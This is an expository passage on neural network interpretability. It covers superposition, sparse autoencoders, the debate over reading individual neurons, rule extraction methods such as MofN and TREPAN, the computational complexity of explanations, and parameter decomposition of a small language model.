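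A network that keeps only two of the five features has no error when one of those two is present and an error of 1 when any of the other three is. If all five are equally likely to be the one present, its average error is 0.6, so the pentagon is better. Without ReLU, the negative readouts would also count, and the pentagon's error would rise to 1.5. This is why Elhage and colleagues found superposition in the ReLU network but not in a purely linear version. Trained networks also use a small negative bias to cut off weak false signals and compensate with slightly longer directions.

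The pentagon fails when several features are present together. Adding directions 1 and 3 gives 0.618 times direction 2, so the network outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present. If all five features are present at full strength, their directions sum to zero and the network outputs zero for each one. Its error is then 5, compared with 3 for the network that keeps only two features.

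Sparsity makes such collisions uncommon. If each of the five features is present in one input out of ten, 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more of them, compared with 81 per cent if each is present in half the inputs.

The table also shows why neither neuron has a meaning of its own. A value of 0.309 on neuron 1 could come from feature 2, feature 5 or a weak feature 1. Rotating the pentagon changes the numbers in the table but not the overlaps, so the outputs stay the same. This is possible because the hidden layer has no activation function. In a layer where ReLU acts on each neuron separately, aligning features with neurons has some advantage, but the features can't each have a separate neuron if there are more features than neurons.

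### How much room each feature gets

Allocated capacity measures how far a feature has its direction to itself:

C_i = (v_i · v_i)² / Σ_j (v_i · v_j)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i. For a feature in the pentagon, the top is 1 and the bottom is

1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5

so each feature has a capacity of 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of hidden neurons. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an isolated opposite pair has 0.5. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so more room for one feature eventually means less for others.

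Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, point out that a linear readout can be perfect only at a capacity of 1. Below that, overlapping features add noise, however well the next layer has adapted. (Later training can change both the capacity and the readout.)

A network can fail to represent a rare feature at all. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and made one of them rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the rare feature had no direction. Features that always occur together can also merge. If the network has room for only one of them, it keeps their sum and discards the difference. If a medical network did this with pregnancy and fast treatment, no later analysis of that layer could separate them.

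It is hard to say how much of this carries over to networks trained on real data, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that these neurons can arise incidentally, from noise or from a penalty that favours sparse activity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that training can settle into polysemantic solutions that good performance doesn't require.

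The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a network can store many features in relatively few neurons. Computing with those features is subject to a tighter limit. *Spectral Superposition* cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as m log m. This limits how far computations can share weights, but each weight is still used in many of them.

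### Why a large weight may not matter much

In the pentagon, any weight leading out of neuron 1 multiplies signals from all five features, so changing it for one feature also affects the other four. Even in networks without superposition, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

One reason is correlated inputs, such as the 17 findings that the pneumonia network received in two forms. In the extreme case, two inputs always have the same value, and only the sum of their weights affects the output. If the correct sum is 2, the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give the same predictions. An analyst could take the zero to mean that the input is irrelevant, or the −3 to mean that the finding protects patients. The pairs would give different predictions only in a case where the two inputs differed.

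A weight's size also depends on the input's unit of measurement. A model that takes temperature in Celsius needs a weight 1.8 times as large, and a different bias, to make the same predictions as a model that takes Fahrenheit. Rescaling a ReLU unit, as described earlier, similarly changes the size of weights inside the network without changing its predictions.

Finally, the effects of large weights can cancel. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(5x), and their outgoing weights are 3 and −2.9. For positive x, their contributions are 15x and −14.5x, which add up to only 0.5x. Switching off one unit to see what it does would change the output far more than switching off both.

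### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions rather than on neurons, an analyst needs a way to find the directions. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes it as essentially a two-layer perceptron with a penalty that encourages sparse activity. It takes a layer's activation a as its input and learns to reproduce it:

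f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

a′ = W_dec f + b_pre

loss = |a − a′|² + λ Σ f_i

The list f is longer than a, often many times longer, and the last term keeps most of the entries in f at zero. λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec. Some versions cap the number of active entries instead of using a penalty. After training, each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, and f shows which candidates are active on a given input. A person or a language model then labels each candidate by looking at the inputs that activate it.

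With luck, an SAE with five hidden units would recover the five directions of the pentagon, but it could still misidentify which features are present. When features 1 and 3 occur together at full strength, the SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly by using both, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or by using only feature 2 at 0.618, with a penalty of 0.618λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, which here gives the wrong features. No method that uses only that layer's activations can distinguish between two causes that produce the same activation.

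The sparsity penalty also causes two faults. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so "asthma" might become "asthma in young patients" and "asthma in old patients". In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific one covers. A feature that seems to mean "asthma" might then fail to activate for severe asthma, because the penalty is lower for one active entry than for two. An auditor who trusted the label would miss the severe cases. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can also learn partly different features.

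The parts of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually reduced prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion from loss to computing power is rough, but it is useful because small changes in loss can seem unimportant, although late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation.

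A readable feature may not reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points out that SAEs and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. One possible reason is that the input data already have structure that random layers preserve. Some features found in trained networks clearly do come from learning, but the usual summary scores don't reliably identify them.

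SAEs remain in use despite these problems. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labelled examples often do better in practical tests. They also question whether SAEs are needed to find compact explanations.

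### The case for reading neurons directly

Arora and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer whose layers each contain a small feedforward network, the MLP block. They looked for the smallest set of components that would make the model choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the MLP block, which mixes many neurons together. Measuring the hidden neurons instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method of ranking components, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features no longer had an advantage over neurons.

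In October 2026 Nick Cammarata went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to find that evidence. The classifier's best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a V shape they share.

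The experiments on network design are more persuasive than a new reading of one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type, rather than combining unrelated ones.

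Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that roughly another 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in such models. An apparent mixture is often one pattern that has branched out. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one considers.

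A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart closely related passages. The descriptions also worked best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

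A neuron's effect on the output may be easier to understand than the inputs that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password cracker and about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

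Even when individual neurons are readable, a model can use too many of them for a person to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on extra loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, the share kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent when the count included an MLP block that is always active.

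Showing that a model needs certain neurons doesn't establish what they encode. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

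In a second experiment, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from one question into another to change the answer. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone, especially when the model was less sure. One would expect this redundancy from a distributed representation, even if each neuron has a sensible label.

Other researchers doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

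There is now fairly strong evidence that many neurons have a short, useful description, at least for strong activations in current language models. The evidence is much weaker that these descriptions are enough for the record of content, which must also include rare patterns. A neuron described as "asthma" might also respond weakly to pregnancy, and the label would still pass a test on the neuron's strongest activations. These results also come from large models trained on huge amounts of text, so they are weak evidence about a network as small as the pneumonia one.

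### Features that are not single directions

Superposition and SAEs both rest on the assumption that each feature is one direction. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and they don't settle on a definition of a feature. They prefer to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Limiting features to concepts that people already understand would exclude anything new that a network has learned.

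The modular addition networks show a limit of the assumption. Some of them placed 59 numbers around a circle and used each number's angle, which takes two dimensions to represent. An SAE gives each of its units one direction, so it would have to describe the circle as a set of separate arcs, and a larger SAE could divide it into more of them. Each arc might get an accurate label, such as "numbers near 20", but the list of labels would not show that the arcs form a circle or that the network adds numbers by using their angles.

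## Translating a trained network into logical rules

Even accurate labels for neurons or features don't explain how the network combines them into an output. Rule extraction tries to explain this by translating a trained network into statements such as "if x1 is on and x2 is off, predict class A". If it succeeds, the network has something like MYCIN's printable rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. It dates the first method to 1988 and describes a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

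Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe only how its output depends on its input.

### Searching for inputs that switch a unit on

The simplest decompositional method looks for sets of inputs that are enough to turn a unit on. Towell and Shavlik considered this method the state of the art in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), and built a version of it, SUBSET, to compare with their own.

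SUBSET turns a trained network's weights and biases into a list of if-then rules for each unit. It assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so a unit is on when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. The method checks single inputs, then pairs, then larger sets, and keeps those whose weights add up to more than the threshold. Inputs with negative weights can hold the unit off, so a rule may also require some inputs to be absent. The method then drops any rule that a shorter one already covers.

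The list can become very long. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 4.5, so it turns on when at least five inputs are on. The search first rejects all 385 sets of one to four inputs. Every set of five works, and there are

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

of them. Larger sets add nothing new, so the unit becomes 252 rules with five conditions each. None is redundant, because each covers a case that the others miss. For a unit that needs ten of twenty inputs, the number is 184,756.

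Practical versions therefore limit the search. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in 1988 and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. On the ten-input unit, the same limit would produce no rules.

Towell and Shavlik limited the number of sets instead, and tested SUBSET on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters (short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene) in 106 sequences, and the other was to find splice junctions (the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA) in 1,000. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The rules gave the same answer as the network on 87 per cent of the training examples for promoters and 86 per cent for splice junctions, but were significantly less accurate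 than the networks on new examples.

### Counting conditions instead of listing them

An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. One such rule, "if at least 5 of these 10 inputs are on, the unit is on," replaces all 252 rules for the ten-input unit. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained this kind of pattern, and designed a method called MofN to search for it directly.

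MofN starts from an unusual kind of network, which Towell and Shavlik built by turning a set of textbook rules into units and connections and then trained with backpropagation. Many hidden units therefore had a name before training began, such as "minus35" for a site where a protein binds to the DNA.

After training, MofN groups each unit's incoming weights by size and replaces every weight with its group's average. It removes groups that don't affect whether the unit turns on, retrains the biases with the weights fixed, and writes each unit as a rule. In one example, a unit has three strong inputs with an average weight of 6.1 and four weak ones with an average of 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs alone give 12.2. If the threshold lies between the two totals, the weak inputs can't change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong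 inputs".

For promoters, MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Several of them still contained weights, and Towell and Shavlik admit that they are "somewhat murky". The rules agreed with the network on 99 per cent of training examples for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. The rules' accuracy on new examples was statistically indistinguishable from the networks' on both problems.

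The extracted rules also showed that, after training, the promoter network no longer used a condition in the textbook rules about the twist of the DNA. Towell and Shavlik had some independent support for this finding, because other learning methods also dropped the condition or seldom used it.

But the entry is readable only because the units already had names. MofN assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit mostly intact, which Towell and Shavlik found was usually true of their networks. The hidden units of most networks, including the pneumonia one, have no names to keep, and nothing ensures that their weights will fall into groups. (Some other designs, such as fuzzy ARTMAP, also make it easier to extract rules.)

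### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided these requirements by ignoring the network's internals. Their method, TREPAN, needs only the training data and a way to run the network on new inputs. It replaces each training example's label with the network's prediction, then grows a decision tree to match those predictions.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data near the bottom of a tree, because each branch receives only some of the examples. TREPAN makes up artificial cases that satisfy the conditions on a branch and runs the network on them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. A split can test one input or an M-of-N condition. TREPAN next expands the node with the highest value of

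reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. It stops when the remaining nodes each give nearly uniform predictions or the tree reaches a size limit, here 15 branching points.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a decision tree directly from the data. All figures are for examples not used in training.

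| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, averaging 9 to 12 branching points. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10, compared with 155 for C4.5's. TREPAN suits anyone who wants a readable model and can accept slightly lower accuracy than the original network's.

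They are less reassuring as an audit of the network. For heart disease, a fidelity of 94.1 per cent means that the tree and the network gave different predictions for about 18 of the 303 patients. TREPAN also gives low priority to branches that very few patients reach, even if the tree copies the network badly there. In these experiments, a node could become an end point once there was enough statistical confidence that at least 95 per cent of its cases had the same prediction, so the tree could omit rare exceptions. TREPAN also draws each input of an artificial case from its own distribution, ignoring most correlations between inputs, so part of the tree may describe how the network classifies patients who could not exist.

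### Why matching outputs are not enough

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the network give the same output. Rules are faithful if they describe the steps the network takes to reach that output. In the XOR example, the rule "the output is on if exactly one input is on" has perfect fidelity to both the counting network and the difference network on the four training inputs, but it isn't faithful to either because it doesn't describe their hidden layers.

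Extracting rules unit by unit gives a different result for each network:

| Unit | Counting network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| h1 is on if | at least 1 of the 2 inputs is on | x1 is on and x2 is off |
| h2 is on if | both inputs are on | x2 is on and x1 is off |
| Output is on if | h1 is on and h2 is off | h1 or h2 is on |

These rules are much closer to the computation but still simplify it. In the counting network, for example, "on" covers h1 values of both 1 and 2.

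Higher fidelity doesn't show that extracted rules describe how a network works inside, because fidelity depends only on outputs. Any set of rules gets the same score on two networks with the same outputs, even if the networks work differently inside. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could also extract trees from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no hidden units. If that classifier and a neural network made the same predictions, the same tree would fit both equally well.

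Extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on artificial problems with 432 possible cases and a known answer, such as "exactly two of these six conditions hold". They gave the networks starting rules with deliberate errors, then increased the training sample until both the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one of the variants they plotted, the rules reached full accuracy with fewer examples than the network, which was still making mistakes that the rules did not.

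In the splice-junction results, the MofN rules agreed with the network on 95 per cent of the training examples it classified correctly, but on only 31 per cent of those it got wrong. For promoters, the second figure was only 10 per cent. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the method removing small weights that had fitted quirks of the training data. This helps a biologist who wants to know the true rule, but an auditor usually wants to find the network's mistakes, and the rules do not reproduce most of them.

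Rules that don't reflect how a network computes its outputs can still be useful if they match those outputs on every possible input. A doctor could use them to find every type of patient the network would score as low risk. But such rules are hard to find, or even to check.

### How hard exact explanations are

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and those that are also in NP are called NP-complete. Most researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems.

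Finding a minimal set of rules for a trained network is NP-hard; the usual reference for this result is Golea (1996), *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND and ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, so a network of ReLU units can compute any logical formula. If no combination of inputs makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and the smallest set of rules for when it outputs 1 is empty. A fast method for finding the smallest set would therefore determine whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

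Checking extracted rules can be hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers whether a set of rules is free of contradictions and whether it gives an answer for every input. Both problems are co-NP-hard when the rules can combine linear inequalities. For problems in co-NP, a "no" answer can be checked quickly, since one counterexample is enough.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model on three queries, using inputs that are each 0 or 1. To illustrate the queries, suppose seven of the ten-input unit's inputs are on, so the unit is on.

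- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? Here it takes three changes, which leave four inputs on.
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the output, whatever the others are? Here any five of the active inputs do.
- Counting completions: if some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest turn the output on? With two inputs fixed as on, 219 of the 256 settings do.

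| Query | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP problem could be solved in one step. The task here is to find a set of inputs, and checking a candidate set means ruling out every counterexample. That check by itself is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, but takes polynomial time for trees and linear models. #P contains problems that require counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

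All three queries are harder to answer for multilayer perceptrons than for decision trees, and two are harder than for linear models. Exact counting is equally hard for perceptrons and linear models, but Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can approximate the count for linear models and, under standard assumptions, not for perceptrons. Decision trees and linear models each have hard queries too. For example, finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree. A perceptron needs only a few layers for the queries to become hard, and more layers can make them harder. In a finer analysis that limits the precision of the weights and makes another standard assumption, the minimum change query is harder for 36 layers than for 6.

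Each of these queries concerns a single case, so an answer covers less than a record of everything the network encodes would. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour. They found many versions of this search intractable in multilayer perceptrons, including some that require only an approximate answer.

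Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal that is much easier to reach. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and has at least one component whose removal would stop it from doing so. Adolfi and colleagues' method finds one by binary search, which takes only about ten tests for a network with a thousand components. But the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary, and each test can be slow.

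### What the theorems leave open

These are all worst-case results. If the standard assumptions hold, no method is both exact and fast on every network, but a method may still work well on the network a hospital uses. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear models in general, but for the ten-input unit it took only a line of arithmetic because the weights are equal. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is also fast for any linear model with small whole-number weights. They list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

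Small networks can be manageable because they have few cases to list. A network with one hidden layer of eight ReLU units has at most 2^8, or 256, combinations of active and inactive units. For each combination, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so an analyst could list them all. With 80 units, the size of NETtalk's hidden layer, the limit is more than 10^24. Training might produce networks much simpler than this limit suggests, but no theorem here guarantees that it does.

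An analyst can also prove a rule for a limited range of inputs without describing the whole network. In the 1990s Sebastian Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through a network instead of single values. In the difference network, suppose x1 lies between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.7 and 1, so h1 does too, while h2 is zero. The output must be at least 0.7. This proves a rule for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Craven and Shavlik note that Thrun's method could check an M-of-N rule against a network but had no way to search for a short set of rules.

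Modern verification programs use much more refined versions of this idea. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies one to circuits. The method starts with the whole network and tries removing components one at a time by fixing them at zero. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit's output differs from the full network's by no more than a set tolerance, for every input within a small distance of chosen examples.

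On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the proven circuits averaged about 16 neurons and took about ten minutes each to find. The usual method, which tests a sample of inputs, found circuits of about 13 neurons in 0.3 seconds, but only 19 per cent of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each proven circuit took about 50 minutes to find, and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance. Across all four image datasets, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the sampled circuits did so, compared with all of the proven ones. The guarantee was therefore worth the small increase in circuit size, at least for inputs close to the examples.

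The method does not yet scale to large models. Hadad and colleagues used standard image networks from a verification competition, and their average circuit size ranged from about 5 to 66 components. A component was a single neuron for MNIST and a whole image filter for the other datasets. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit faithful when its output matches the network's, which is closer to what rule extraction calls fidelity. Their toy example shows that matching the output is not enough to identify how the network computes it. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and combines six components by XOR. One component copies x2, two copy x1, two compute x1 XOR x2, and the last is always zero. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2. The component that copies x2 reproduces this output alone.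 So does a circuit that XORs one copy of x1 with one copy of x1 XOR x2, because the two x1 terms cancel. Both circuits match the network on every input and neither contains an unnecessary component, but they give different explanations of how the network computes x2.

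## Recovering mechanisms from the weights, and whether two analysts agree

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to settle which account of a network is right by splitting its weights into parts that add up to the original weights, in the hope that each part does one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They reasoned that gradient descent builds a network's mechanisms into its weights, so analysts should look for them there.

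Current versions use rank-one parts. Each part has a read direction r and a write direction u. It measures how strongly the incoming signal points along r and passes on that amount of u. A weight matrix W is then a sum:

W = u_1 r_1ᵀ + u_2 r_2ᵀ + … + u_C r_Cᵀ

A weight matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, most of them useless. The pentagon network, which stores five features on two neurons, has a first weight matrix with two rows and five columns. Splitting it by rows gives one part per neuron, but four of the five features need both parts. Splitting it by columns gives five parts, each of which maps one feature to one direction of the pentagon. When only feature 2 is present, an analyst can delete the other four parts without changing the hidden layer.

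A good decomposition should therefore meet three requirements:

- The parts sum to the original weights.
- Any single input needs only a few of them.
- The analyst can remove the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

The third requirement is needed because a false explanation can easily satisfy the first two. Suppose a network multiplies every patient's blood pressure by a single weight of 2. An analyst splits the weight into parts of 2, 2 and −2, and reports that one part handles patients with asthma, another handles everyone else, and the −2 is never needed. This split meets the first two requirements because the parts sum to 2 and each patient gets the right result from a single part. But the network treats the two groups identically. The split fails the third requirement because leaving the "everyone else" part on for a patient with asthma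 multiplies their blood pressure by 4 instead of 2.

### From toy networks to a small language model

In Braun and colleagues' version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part was as large as the whole network. The method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input, kept the few highest-ranked parts, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty kept each part simple. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

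This was too expensive for anything much larger, because a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. The analyst also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and gradients often misjudge importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one parts and replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. A small auxiliary network predicts a number g for each part on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then multiplies the part by

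m = g + (1 − g) × s

where s is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. Training adjusts the parts so that the output survives these random removals, and penalises high values of g so that the auxiliary network can't simply mark everything as needed.

The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the attribution-based version had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then extended the method to small transformers. A mechanism that spans several layers still appears as several rank-one parts, which someone has to group by hand.

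Random removals are a weak test if only a few combinations do damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) therefore added an adversarial search, which uses gradients to look for the removals that harm the output most. They also penalized parts that were needed for many inputs, after noticing that some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs. With these changes they decomposed a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters.

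They allotted 38,912 parts to its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. About 10,000 parts were used, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Many respond to something recognisable. One part in an attention layer, for example, responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones the analyst keeps. The last column below gives the share of its training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

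| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An explanation that mentions only the needed parts thus describes a noticeably worse model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10 per cent for a sparse autoencoder that replaced one layer of GPT-4, whereas their own figures cover the whole of the network they decomposed. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size, but the result for parameter decomposition looks respectable.

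The removal test gave a less favorable result, showing that some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions separate. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because a long enough search can exploit faint noise from idle parts, but they have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough.

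In another test, which went better, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original allotment, and the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate an MLP block and are also prone to feature splitting, used nearly all the extra capacity. The stable count is fairly good evidence that the analyst's choice of size does not determine the parts, and most feature dictionaries lack such evidence.

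The decomposition still falls short of an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it leaves out what happens when several parts feed the same nonlinear unit.

### Editing one part by hand

If a part really is a mechanism, changing it should alter one behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in an MLP block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely:

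W′ = W + (u_new − u) rᵀ

The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces. For comparison, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it did better on both counts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is decent evidence that this part controls the behaviour, but it doesn't show that most behaviours have a part that can be edited so easily.

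*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a variant that needs less compute. It decomposes only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs into small parts and puts the rest of each weight matrix into one large catch-all part. During training, the method removes varying amounts of the catch-all on the chosen inputs, so the small parts have to do the computation. On ordinary text it leaves the catch-all in place, which discourages small parts that interfere with unrelated inputs.

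They applied this to the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, as the target. It took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 parts. A model built from these parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language tested. Removing selected parts from the original model worsened its performance on CSS but not on the other languages.

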